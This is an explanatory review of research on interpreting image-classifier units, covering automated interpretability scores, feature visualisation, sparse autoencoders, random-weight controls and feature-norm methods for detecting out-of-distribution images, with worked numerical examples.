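Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated a test that earlier researchers had given to people. A participant sees pictures that activate a unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly. They then choose which of two new pictures, one of each kind, belongs with the strong set, so guessing would be right half the time.

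In the automatic version, a model called DreamSim replaces the participant. It rates how alike two pictures look, and its developers tuned it to match human judgements. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strong and weak sets, q⁺ and q⁻ the two new pictures, and s(q, E) the average similarity of a picture to a set. Then

Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ turns a number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to human results. Suppose the strong new picture has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.4 to the weak one, while the weak new picture has 0.3 and 0.5. The differences are 0.2 and −0.2, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 0.4 and p is above one half. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new pictures.

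The score's correlation with people's success on individual units was 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann and colleagues then chose the highest- and lowest-scoring units in two networks and tested 236 people on them. As the score predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the low-scoring units.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that using human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet, an early design also known as Inception-V1, scored highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5 between accuracy and average score.

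A similar trend appeared within a single training run. The average score of a ResNet-50 rose to about 0.93 during its first pass through the training pictures, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that a network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to describe.

Some of the decline could come from the test itself, which gives higher scores to units whose most strongly activating images look alike. A unit that responded to all kinds of musical instruments might score poorly, even though people could easily name it. The agreement with human results makes this less likely to explain the whole decline, but those results came from only nine models. The main form of the score also uses only extreme activations and doesn't test whether the network uses the unit.

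### Optimised pictures and real photographs

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined whether feature visualisation is reliable and showed that a unit's optimised picture can be completely unrelated to what the unit does on ordinary photographs. They had deliberately altered the networks that gave this result, so they also tested unaltered ones.

One test used the class scores of Inception-V1, whose correct names are known in advance. The researchers optimised a picture for each class, such as "crocodile", and compared the network's activations on it with those on real photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0, and activations on an optimised crocodile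 were about as similar to those on a real crocodile as to those on a flower or a pizza. The similarity increased only in the last third.

This suggests that the network produces a high score for the optimised picture through different processing than it uses for real photographs, which makes the picture a poor guide to how the network recognises crocodiles. The name "crocodile" is still correct, because that unit is the crocodile score by design.

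Geirhos and colleagues also looked for feature maps that stay at zero on every picture in the ImageNet training set. They found 8 in ResNet-18, 156 in ResNet-50 (0.69% of its maps), 433 in ResNet-152 and none in Inception-V1. Pictures optimised to activate these maps looked much like those for active maps. A researcher could therefore give a plausible name to a map that has no role in classifying photographs. The same could happen with the 121 units that never fired in the MNIST network.

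Even an active unit's role depends on where its output goes. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Lehky and Sejnowski of units that appeared to detect edges. The units' outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. Naming a unit from photographs that strongly activate it, or from images optimised to do so, doesn't take these connections into account.

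There is also a theoretical limit on what the pictures can reveal. Suppose a unit's activation depends on two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Compare two possible units:

A = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

B = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

A and B both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so feature visualisation gives identical results for them. But when only the first pixel is white, A is 0.9 and B is 0.1. Someone who saw only the visualisations couldn't tell whether this picture would activate the unit strongly or weakly, even if they knew the unit was linear.

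Geirhos and colleagues prove a more general result. They assume that the user sees the pictures that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, along with both values, and must predict its activation on other pictures. The user can always guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. For functions as varied as those a neural network can compute, no method of interpreting those pictures guarantees a smaller error. No method can even guarantee to identify whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees are possible only for much simpler functions, such as a straight line in one variable. For the question about maximum and minimum, it is sufficient that the function changes slowly enough.

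These are worst-case results, and a unit's name may still be right for most photographs. Geirhos and colleagues say that feature visualisation isn't a dead end. They also found preliminary evidence that units are easier for people to interpret when they behave more linearly at the start of the optimisation. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.36 and was weaker over the whole optimisation.

### Different units with the same logits

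Naming units also assumes that they are the right pieces to name. The logits alone can't establish this. Let a be the feature vector, W the head's weights and b the biases. Choose any matrix M that has an inverse, replace a with Ma, and replace W with WM⁻¹. The logits don't change:

z = (WM⁻¹)(Ma) + b = Wa + b

Suppose a network has two units with activations of 3 and 1. We replace them with two new units, one equal to their sum and the other to their difference, and adjust the weights to compensate.

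| Unit | Activation | Cat weight | Dog weight | Contribution to cat | Contribution to dog | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Original unit 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Logit | | | | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| New unit 1 (sum) | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| New unit 2 (difference) | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Logit | | | | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Both versions give the same logits for every picture, but every contribution is different. The more active unit favours cat over dog in the first version and dog over cat in the second. The last column changes too, so comparing two classes doesn't resolve this ambiguity, although it does remove the one that comes from adding the same vector to every class's weights.

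Ablation doesn't settle the matter either. Setting original unit 1 to zero changes the cat's lead from 3 to −3, while setting the new sum unit to zero raises the lead to 5. Both results are correct, but they describe different changes to the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of problem non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well. Researchers can also use this freedom, as with the class-wise PCA that picked out the bird feeder, which regroups contributions without changing any logit.

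However, the network's design does make its individual units different from most mixtures of them. In ResNet-50, a ReLU acts on each feature map separately before the pooling, so no unit can be negative, although the difference between two units can be. This is a reason to try reading the units directly, but it doesn't guarantee that each one has a simple meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders

Some units seem to mix unrelated things. Norrenbrock and colleagues, for example, found units that responded to both birds and cars. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of feature vectors. With more directions than units, the directions can't all be perpendicular, and one unit helps represent several features.

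A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small second network that turns an activation vector e into a longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the vector:

f = ReLU(W₁e + b₁)

ê = W₂f + b₂

Training reduces the error between ê and e while penalising the size of the numbers in f. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of W₂ is that feature's direction.

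The penalty determines which of the many possible descriptions the autoencoder uses. Suppose e is (2, 2) and three directions are available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder could rebuild e from the first two, each with a strength of 2, or from the diagonal alone, with a strength of about 2.8. The penalty is lower for the diagonal because the strengths sum to about 2.8 instead of 4. If activations often lie along the diagonal, the autoencoder will probably learn a feature for it. However, training doesn't test whether the features make sense to people or whether the network uses them.

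Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a classifier uses such features. The classifier, a ConvNeXt convolutional network, identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the 768 feature maps just before pooling, and it reproduced 99.8% of their variance. Sharma chose eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. None responded to only one part. A landing-gear feature, for example, also responded to parts of the engine.

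When Sharma blurred the region around a feature's strongest response, the predicted aircraft changed in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same size, so the features were in parts of the image that mattered to the prediction. But suppressing a feature at every position lowered the correct class's logit by only 0.098 on average and never changed the prediction. Blurring removes everything the network could use from that region, while suppression removes only one of many features that may carry the same evidence. The study was small and covered only a few hand-picked features, but it shows that a feature with a good name can have little effect on its own.

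In a larger test, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues trained three kinds of autoencoder on activations from three vision transformers, using three sets of photographs. They adapted an automatic test of interpretability from research on language models.

1. Divide each picture into a grid of 16 patches and have a model describe every patch in words.
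2. Take the ten pictures that activate a feature most strongly. Give a language model the descriptions and activations for five of them, and ask it to name what the feature responds to.
3. Give a language model that name and the descriptions for the other five pictures and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation on each patch.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

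The table averages the results over the nine combinations of model and photographs. Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. Overlap is high when some of the autoencoder's directions are nearly the same. The monosemanticity score is higher when the pictures that activate a feature resemble each other.

| Autoencoder | Share of features active | Variance explained | Overlap | Monosemanticity score | Prediction test |
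|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three autoencoders reconstruct the activations well, but the names predict the activations poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.43 in any single combination. The two measures of interpretability also rank the autoencoders differently, with matching pursuit scoring best on the prediction test and worst on monosemanticity. The sparser autoencoders had directions that overlapped more, although the theory behind these autoencoders predicts that descriptions with few active features should go with directions that barely overlap.

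There is little evidence that people would agree with the prediction test. In a survey about two features, one for branches and one for water, the language model's scores on 14 pictures correlated at 0.62 with those of human participants, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that poor patch descriptions could also lower the scores. The study compared autoencoders only with each other. Zimmermann and colleagues compared them with the models' own units in a small exploratory analysis and found no systematic difference in interpretability.

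### The case for reading the units themselves

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on units too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped develop the earlier view that many units mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a unit in Inception-V1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this unit responds to a V shape found in both.

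Cammarata and colleagues found almost no units in the last layer of Inception-V1 that were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for studying it. The essay claims that with later improvements to the design, and no change in the network's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the last layer's units are easy to interpret.

Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the same Inception-V1 as the most interpretable of 835 models, but their score measures something different from Cammarata's judgement. The score is an average over most of the network's layers and tests whether people can match a unit's extreme pictures, whereas Cammarata is judging whether the units of one layer have a coherent purpose. A unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts could score well on the matching test, because a participant can recognise a cat without knowing why the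 unit also responds to cars.

Most of the recent measurements supporting the case for units come from language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that language-model neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Anthropic published related results in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. In one model, a neuron adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

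Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The result also may not hold for units in image classifiers.

In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture of how much researchers understand. A later reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested one part of the argument by measuring how many neurons 23 language models needed to keep active for each token, or piece of text, to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest,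 but the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many. Even if every neuron has a clear name, an explanation of one prediction may involve too many neurons for a person to read.

### Running the method on random weights

A method that produces convincing names for units in a trained network might also produce them for an untrained one. Researchers can check this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and rerunning the analysis. This check became well known in 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter to a prediction. Some maps still looked plausible after the weights were randomized, probably because they reflected the edges and shapes in the picture more than anything the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed the check, though it can still highlight regions that a network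 can't use.

The control matters because a network with random weights still preserves information about the image. A random kernel may respond more to blue than to red, so the photographs that activate it most strongly will have blue in common. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the units of an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance on the matching test, and that many depended heavily on colour. In the X-ray study, a probe could recover patients' race from an untrained network for much the same reason.

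Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of those models. For a sample of features, a language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then judged whether highlighted words in other texts activated it.

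The AUROC of these judgements was similar for trained and random weights in the largest model, but differed more in the smallest models. Scores came close to chance only in another control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each word's representation with new random noise every time the word appeared. Much of what the autoencoders found was therefore already in the text, and the random layers preserved it.

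The features did differ in complexity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, features in later layers mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference, perhaps because a feature for a single word is easy to describe. These results come from language models, and the same comparison could turn out differently for autoencoders trained on image classifiers.

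*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests. The same mistake is easy to make with units. Someone who tests 2,048 units of a ResNet-50 for a link with some property, at the usual 5% threshold, should expect about 100 positive results even if none of the units is related to it.

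A correction for multiple tests removes such false positives, but it doesn't show whether an effect well above chance also appears in a random network. Suppose the names of a trained network's units score 0.85 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, and names from the same network with random weights score 0.75. These results would be highly significant compared with guessing, but most of the gain over 0.5 would not come from training.

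*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how they will measure its errors. For example, the explanation "unit 7 detects feeders" might have to predict the unit's activation on new photographs. Researchers would then report how uncertain the result is and compare it with explicit alternatives. One alternative is a network with random weights. Another is a network in which only one block is random, which tests whether the finding depends on that block. A third replaces the units with random mixtures of themselves, such as the sum and difference of two units. If the mixtures are just as easy to name, ease of naming is no reason to prefer the original units as the pieces to study.

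The paper calls the comparison with random weights a low bar. Passing it suggests that training produced what the method found, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. A name that fails the comparison is weak evidence about what the network learned, though it can still be accurate, since a unit with random weights can respond to blue.

### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

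The neuron that adds "John" and the units in Lehky and Sejnowski's study are both reasons to look at how a unit affects the output. Melander and colleagues built a method called contribution decomposition (CODEC) around this idea. They estimated the contributions of feature maps inside ResNet-50, then applied a sparse autoencoder to those contributions rather than to the activations.

Melander and colleagues summed each feature map's contributions to the network's highest logit over all positions in the map, giving each image one number per map in each of several layers. They then trained an autoencoder to reconstruct these lists of numbers from a small set of recurring patterns, called modes. Each mode is a group of maps that tend to raise the highest logit together. The analysis of modes used only positive contributions, so it left out maps that work by lowering that logit.

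Suppose one map responds to shiny wood, another to hands and a third to grass, and a photograph of a violinist in a park activates all three. An autoencoder trained on activations has to reconstruct all three, but one trained on contributions to "violin" can leave out the grass map if it contributes nothing.

The autoencoder was trained without class labels, but many of its modes were active mainly on pictures of one class. These modes matched classes more closely than modes found from activations, especially in the middle of the network. They also matched classes more closely than single maps, so groups of maps carried information that no single map did.

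To test the modes, the researchers found the one that best matched each class and removed the maps with the largest weights in it. This destroyed the network's ability to recognise the class with fewer changes than removing maps chosen from activations. When they instead kept only the chosen maps, the network could accurately recognise only the target class. Removal became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks they examined, which may mean that the network begins to organise information by class at about that depth.

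A network with random weights couldn't pass these tests, because its accuracy is already at chance, so they are stronger evidence than a score that measures how well the names fit. Melander and colleagues removed groups of maps chosen for their effect on the output, whereas Sharma's test removed a single feature, which never changed the prediction.

People still have to name the modes by looking at pictures. To help, Melander and colleagues traced which pixels affected the output through a given mode's maps. Two modes associated with violins highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in pictures of other classes. These examples make the modes easier to understand, but the removal tests checked only whether the maps mattered to a class, not whether "shiny wood" was the right description.

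The method also worked on a vision transformer, where contributions again gave better targets for removal than activations did. The effects were weaker than in convolutional networks, possibly because the researchers combined contributions across the transformer's tokens as if the tokens were positions in a feature map, which may not be the best approach.

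## Feature length as a sign of unfamiliar images

A classifier assigns every image to one of its classes, even when its training data contained nothing similar. Detecting these out-of-distribution images doesn't require knowing what each unit represents. One of the simplest methods uses only the length of the feature vector, called the feature norm, and treats a short vector as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Most researchers use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations, while others use the L1 norm, the sum of the activations' absolute values. Both norms treat all units the same, regardless of which class they support.

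### Length, angle and confidence

Without the bias, a class's logit is the dot product of its weight vector and the feature vector. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, write this as

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖a‖ · cos θₖ

where ‖wₖ‖ is the length of the weight vector, ‖a‖ is the feature norm and θₖ is the angle between the two vectors. Every class's logit contains the same factor ‖a‖. If the vector becomes longer without changing direction, all the logits grow in proportion, and so do the differences between them. Suppose three classes score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 per unit of length.

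| Feature norm | Logits | Probability of the top class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 37% |
| 5 | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 51% |
| 20 | 6, 4, 2 | 87% |

The same class scores highest each time, but the confidence rises from slightly above one in three, the level of a random guess among three classes, to 87%. Biases can change which class scores highest because they don't grow with the vector. If the second class had a bias of 0.2, it would score highest at length 1 but not at length 5.

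Seo, Lee and Kwak (2021), in *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks*, tested how much classification depends on direction alone by rescaling the feature vectors and class weight vectors of nine ImageNet networks to length 1. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 79.3% to 78.9% for a ResNeXt-101. Rescaling the feature vector can't change the order of the logits unless there are biases, so most of this small loss probably comes from rescaling the weights. The length of the feature vector therefore has almost no effect on which class the network predicts, and it could vary with something else, such as how familiar the image is.

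### A probability model for directions

Seo and colleagues also proposed a model of how the directions of feature vectors are distributed. It uses the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Let u be a direction, meaning a vector of length 1. Its density is

f(u) = C(κ) exp(κ μ·u)

where μ is the central direction, κ controls how tightly directions cluster around it, and C(κ) makes the total probability 1. At 60 degrees from the centre, the density is 37% of its peak if κ is 2, but only 0.7% if κ is 10.

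For class k, Seo and colleagues take μ to be the direction of the class's weights and κ to be ‖wₖ‖‖a‖. The exponent κ μ·u is then ‖wₖ‖‖a‖ cos θₖ, which is the logit. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class k as its density divided by the sum of all the classes' densities:

p(k | u) = C(κₖ) exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ C(κᵢ) exp(zᵢ)

If all the weight vectors have the same length, every class has the same κ, so the constants cancel and the formula becomes the softmax. In real networks the weight vectors differ in length, so the match is only approximate. Seo and colleagues plotted the directions in a small MNIST network with two units in its penultimate layer, and the digits' directions followed the predicted distributions more closely as training went on.

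Under this model, softmax can give a class high probability for an image unlike any in the training data because Bayes' rule divides the probability among the known classes only. Suppose there are two units and two classes, κ is 20, and an image's cosine is 0.2 with the first class and 0 with the second. The first class gets a probability of 98%, although that class's density in the image's direction is almost nine million times lower than at its centre.

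However, the model doesn't predict how long the vectors will be, so it can't explain why unfamiliar images would have shorter ones. The distribution is supposed to describe a vector's direction, but κ depends on that same vector's length. Seo and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the length as a constant. In one application, they set κ to 80 after inspecting the lengths in a trained network.

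### Why familiar images might have longer vectors

The training loss offers one explanation for why unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors. Lengthening the vector of a correctly classified image raises the probability of the right class and lowers the loss, while a shorter vector limits the loss if a hard image is misclassified. Training should therefore lengthen the vectors of images with clear evidence for a class, which unfamiliar images would usually lack.

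Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider this explanation incomplete. They trained a network with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and all the feature vectors became shorter during training. But the vectors for familiar images were still longer than those for unfamiliar ones.

Neural collapse may be another reason unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors. Late in training, the average feature vectors of the classes tend to become equally distant from their common centre, with equal angles between them. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) argues that the training images' vectors need to be long enough to fit this arrangement. This requirement doesn't apply to unfamiliar images, so their vectors can be shorter.

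### A classifier hidden in the layer

Park and colleagues offer a more formal account. In the penultimate layer, it amounts to replacing each of the head's weights with its sign, +1 if the weight is positive and −1 otherwise. The result is a cruder classifier, which they call a hidden classifier. Its score for class k is

hₖ = Σⱼ sign(wₖⱼ) aⱼ

This is the total activation of the units that favour the class minus the total activation of the rest. If every active unit favours the class, nothing is subtracted and the score equals the L1 norm. In general, Park and colleagues prove that

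0 ≤ ‖a‖₁ − hₖ ≤ (maxⱼ |aⱼ|) · Σⱼ |sign(aⱼ) − sign(wₖⱼ)|

where the sign of an inactive unit also counts as −1. The norm is never smaller than any hidden score, and the gap shrinks as the pattern of active and inactive units comes to match the signs of the class's weights. The proof also covers earlier layers, where the weights have to be replaced with a matrix that changes from image to image.

The toy cat-and-dog network has activations of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, so its L1 norm is 3.5. The cat weights are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2, and their signs give a hidden cat score of 2.0 − 0.5 + 1.0 = 2.5. This is 1.0 below the norm, within the bound of 4.0. The dog weights are all positive, so the hidden dog score is 3.5, equal to the norm. This is the hidden classifier's top score, so it predicts dog, while the real head predicts cat.

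To rule out such cases, the theorem requires that

- for the right class, every active unit has a positive weight and every inactive unit has a zero or negative one
- for every other class, the hidden score is below zero.

Under these conditions, the hidden classifier is right and its top score equals the L1 norm. Park and colleagues derive this for fully connected networks without biases, and argue that it also holds with biases if the network doesn't classify mainly through them.

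These conditions are hard for a penultimate layer to meet. The head's weights are the same for every picture, so all the pictures of a class would have to activate exactly the same units. In a ResNet-50, a unit is zero only if its feature map is zero at all 49 positions, so most units are likely to be at least slightly active. The first condition would then require almost all of a class's weights to be positive. The theorem is better read as describing a tendency. Park and colleagues found that the gap between the norm and the hidden score shrank as they trained small networks on CIFAR-10.

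Their detection results also suggest that the L1 norm matches the hidden classifier's top score imperfectly. They tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with five collections of unfamiliar images. The top score separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.924 for the L1 norm. If the score and the norm were equal for every image, their AUROCs would be equal too.

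The theorem concerns the L1 norm, and Park and colleagues extend it to other norms with a standard inequality. For a vector with d entries, the L1 norm lies between the L2 norm and √d times the L2 norm. With 2,048 units, √d is about 45, so these bounds are loose. The two norms can also rank vectors differently. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) has a larger L1 norm than (3, 0, 0, 0), at 4 versus 3, but a smaller L2 norm, at 2 versus 3.

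### The missing step

Even if the norm always equalled the hidden classifier's confidence, unfamiliar images would have small norms only if the hidden classifier were less confident about them. Park and colleagues prove that if the hidden classifier's top score is sufficiently lower for an unfamiliar image than for every familiar image, then the norm is lower too. To support this condition, they cite earlier theoretical work in which classifiers are less confident about unfamiliar images under certain assumptions.

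The theorem therefore explains feature length in terms of the classifier's confidence, but classifiers can be highly confident about unfamiliar images, which is the problem feature length was supposed to help with. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their score may inherit the weaknesses of detectors that rely on a classifier's output. For instance, an ImageNet network that labels a bird feeder "hummingbird" with high confidence might well produce a long feature vector for it.

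### Five ways of labelling the same pictures

The hidden-classifier account doesn't depend on what the classes mean. Park and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on the same CIFAR-10 pictures with five kinds of label. They then checked whether the norm separated unfamiliar images from the training pictures, and also from CIFAR-10 pictures the network had not seen.

| Label of each training picture | Separated from training pictures | Separated from new pictures |
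|---|---|---|
| Its object class | Yes | Yes |
| A class of its own, with randomly altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| A class of its own, without altered copies | Yes | No |
| 0 or 1, chosen at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every picture | No | No |

If every training picture has the same label, the network has no classes to distinguish, and the norm carries no useful signal. Any other labelling, even a random one, gives the training pictures larger norms. But a network can learn random labels only by memorising the pictures, so a new photograph of a cat, judged by its norm, looks as unfamiliar as a photograph of something outside CIFAR-10. The norm helps identify unfamiliar images only when the training pictures in a class have features in common that also appear in new pictures of that class.

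This is good evidence that a large norm doesn't require meaningful classes. It also means researchers have to compare unfamiliar images with new images of familiar kinds. If they used the training images instead, the norm could look useful when it only reflects which images the network memorised.

### Counting the inactive units

Park and colleagues argue that the ordinary norm misses part of the signal. The hidden classifier's score for the right class rises both when units that favour the class become more active and when other units become less active. A ReLU unit's output can't go below zero, so an inactive unit adds nothing to the norm. They propose a negative-aware norm, which divides the L1 norm by the number of active units to give the average activation of those units. The vectors (4, 4, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have an L1 norm of 8, but their negative-aware norms are 4 and 2.

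The table gives the AUROC for separating new images of familiar kinds from unfamiliar images, averaged over four or five collections of unfamiliar images. Some networks had a small extra network, called a projection head, after the usual penultimate layer. For those, Park and colleagues measured the norm inside the projection head.

| Network | Training pictures | Layer | L1 norm | Negative-aware norm |
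|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Average pooling | 0.933 | 0.936 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Projection head | 0.924 | 0.949 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Average pooling | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Projection head | 0.580 | 0.923 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Projection head | 0.638 | 0.856 |

The large improvement in the fourth row, from an AUROC little better than guessing to 0.923, comes from a network with a projection head. At the usual penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, the correction slightly lowers the AUROC. Park and colleagues suggest that the network can't easily switch units off in the average-pooling layer.

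For the ResNet-50 with a projection head, most of the signal comes from the number of active units rather than from feature length. Across seven collections of unfamiliar images, the number of active units alone gave an AUROC of 0.844, the L1 norm gave 0.604, and the two combined gave 0.874.

For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the most relevant result is therefore 0.871. Feature length does help distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but it is a weak basis for flagging them. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images pass, 45% of unfamiliar images would pass too.

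### Better separation in an earlier block

Length sometimes separates familiar from unfamiliar images better when it is measured before the last layers. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared the length, or norm, of the feature maps after different blocks of layers. Familiar and unfamiliar images had similar norms after the last block but were much easier to separate after the block before it.

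Yu and colleagues calculate the L2 norm of the positive values in each feature map and average it over all the maps. To choose a block without using unfamiliar images, they cut each training picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces, which keeps the edges and textures but destroys the object. They then choose the block in which the original's norm is largest relative to the shuffled version's.

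This method selected the second-to-last block for three networks, including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the third-to-last for another. It selected the last block for VGG16 and MobileNetV3, so the last block isn't always a worse choice. With the selected block, the ResNet-50 reached an average AUROC of 0.916 across four image collections. Park and colleagues got 0.871 on the same collections with the L1 norm of the average-pooling layer, but the two groups used different formulas for the norm.

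The results varied with the kind of unfamiliar image. The table compares the AUROC of the ResNet-18's softmax probability with that of its chosen block's norm.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax probability | Norm of the chosen block |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.922 | 0.987 |
| Textures | 0.896 | 0.923 |
| Scenes | 0.884 | 0.846 |
| Average of six collections | 0.919 | 0.944 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the differences to the images' visual complexity. Simple images, such as house numbers, had low norms in every block except the last. Very detailed images had larger norms than familiar ones in the early blocks, where units respond to edges, and smaller norms in later blocks, where units respond to objects. On the scenes, which were about as complex as the CIFAR-10 pictures, the norm did worse than the softmax probability. The norm in earlier blocks therefore partly measures how much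 detail an image contains, which helps only if unfamiliar images have more or less detail than familiar ones.

Yu and colleagues also replaced the last block's feature length in the logit formula with the chosen block's, keeping the angles the same. This raised the AUROC of the ResNet-18's softmax probability from 0.919 to 0.947 and also helped in the two other CIFAR-10 networks they tested. The last block's feature length had been making these networks too confident about unfamiliar images.

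They suspect that the order of operations inside a ResNet block contributes to this. Each block normalises its output and then adds it to its input, which may enlarge the norms of unfamiliar images. When they built a ResNet-18 that normalises before the convolution instead, the average AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.959.

### Training with the length removed

The length of a feature vector can be a much better sign of an unfamiliar image if the network can't use that length during training. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, divided each feature vector by its length before passing it to the head, so the head received only the vector's direction. They used the original length as the warning signal.

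A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 for 60 passes through the data reached an AUROC of 0.974 in distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, and 0.887 in distinguishing them from the similar images in CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes, the AUROCs were 0.986 and 0.904. Haas and colleagues report that norms were also larger for familiar images after ordinary training, but that the difference was too subtle for a detector based on it to compete with others.

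Haas and colleagues explain this with neural collapse, the theory others use to explain why training vectors are long. In the state with the lowest loss, all the classes' vectors have equal lengths, so ordinary training makes the lengths more alike and removes information about individual pictures. With normalisation, the network divides each vector by its length, so the head receives vectors of equal length anyway and the original lengths can vary. In their measurements, the lengths became more alike during ordinary training and less alike with normalisation.

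Haas and colleagues explain why familiar images should end up with longer vectors by looking at how training changes a vector. Stretching the vector no longer affects the loss, so training always pushes it at right angles to its current direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, a sideways step makes a vector longer. For example, a vector of length 3 that moves sideways by 1 ends up with length √10, or about 3.16. In their experiments, the vectors that were longest at the end of training had also changed the most. They then suggest that training makes the most adjustments for features that many pictures share, so length would measure how common an image's features are. This suggestion is plausible but less well supported, and they say the link isn't guaranteed for every network or dataset.

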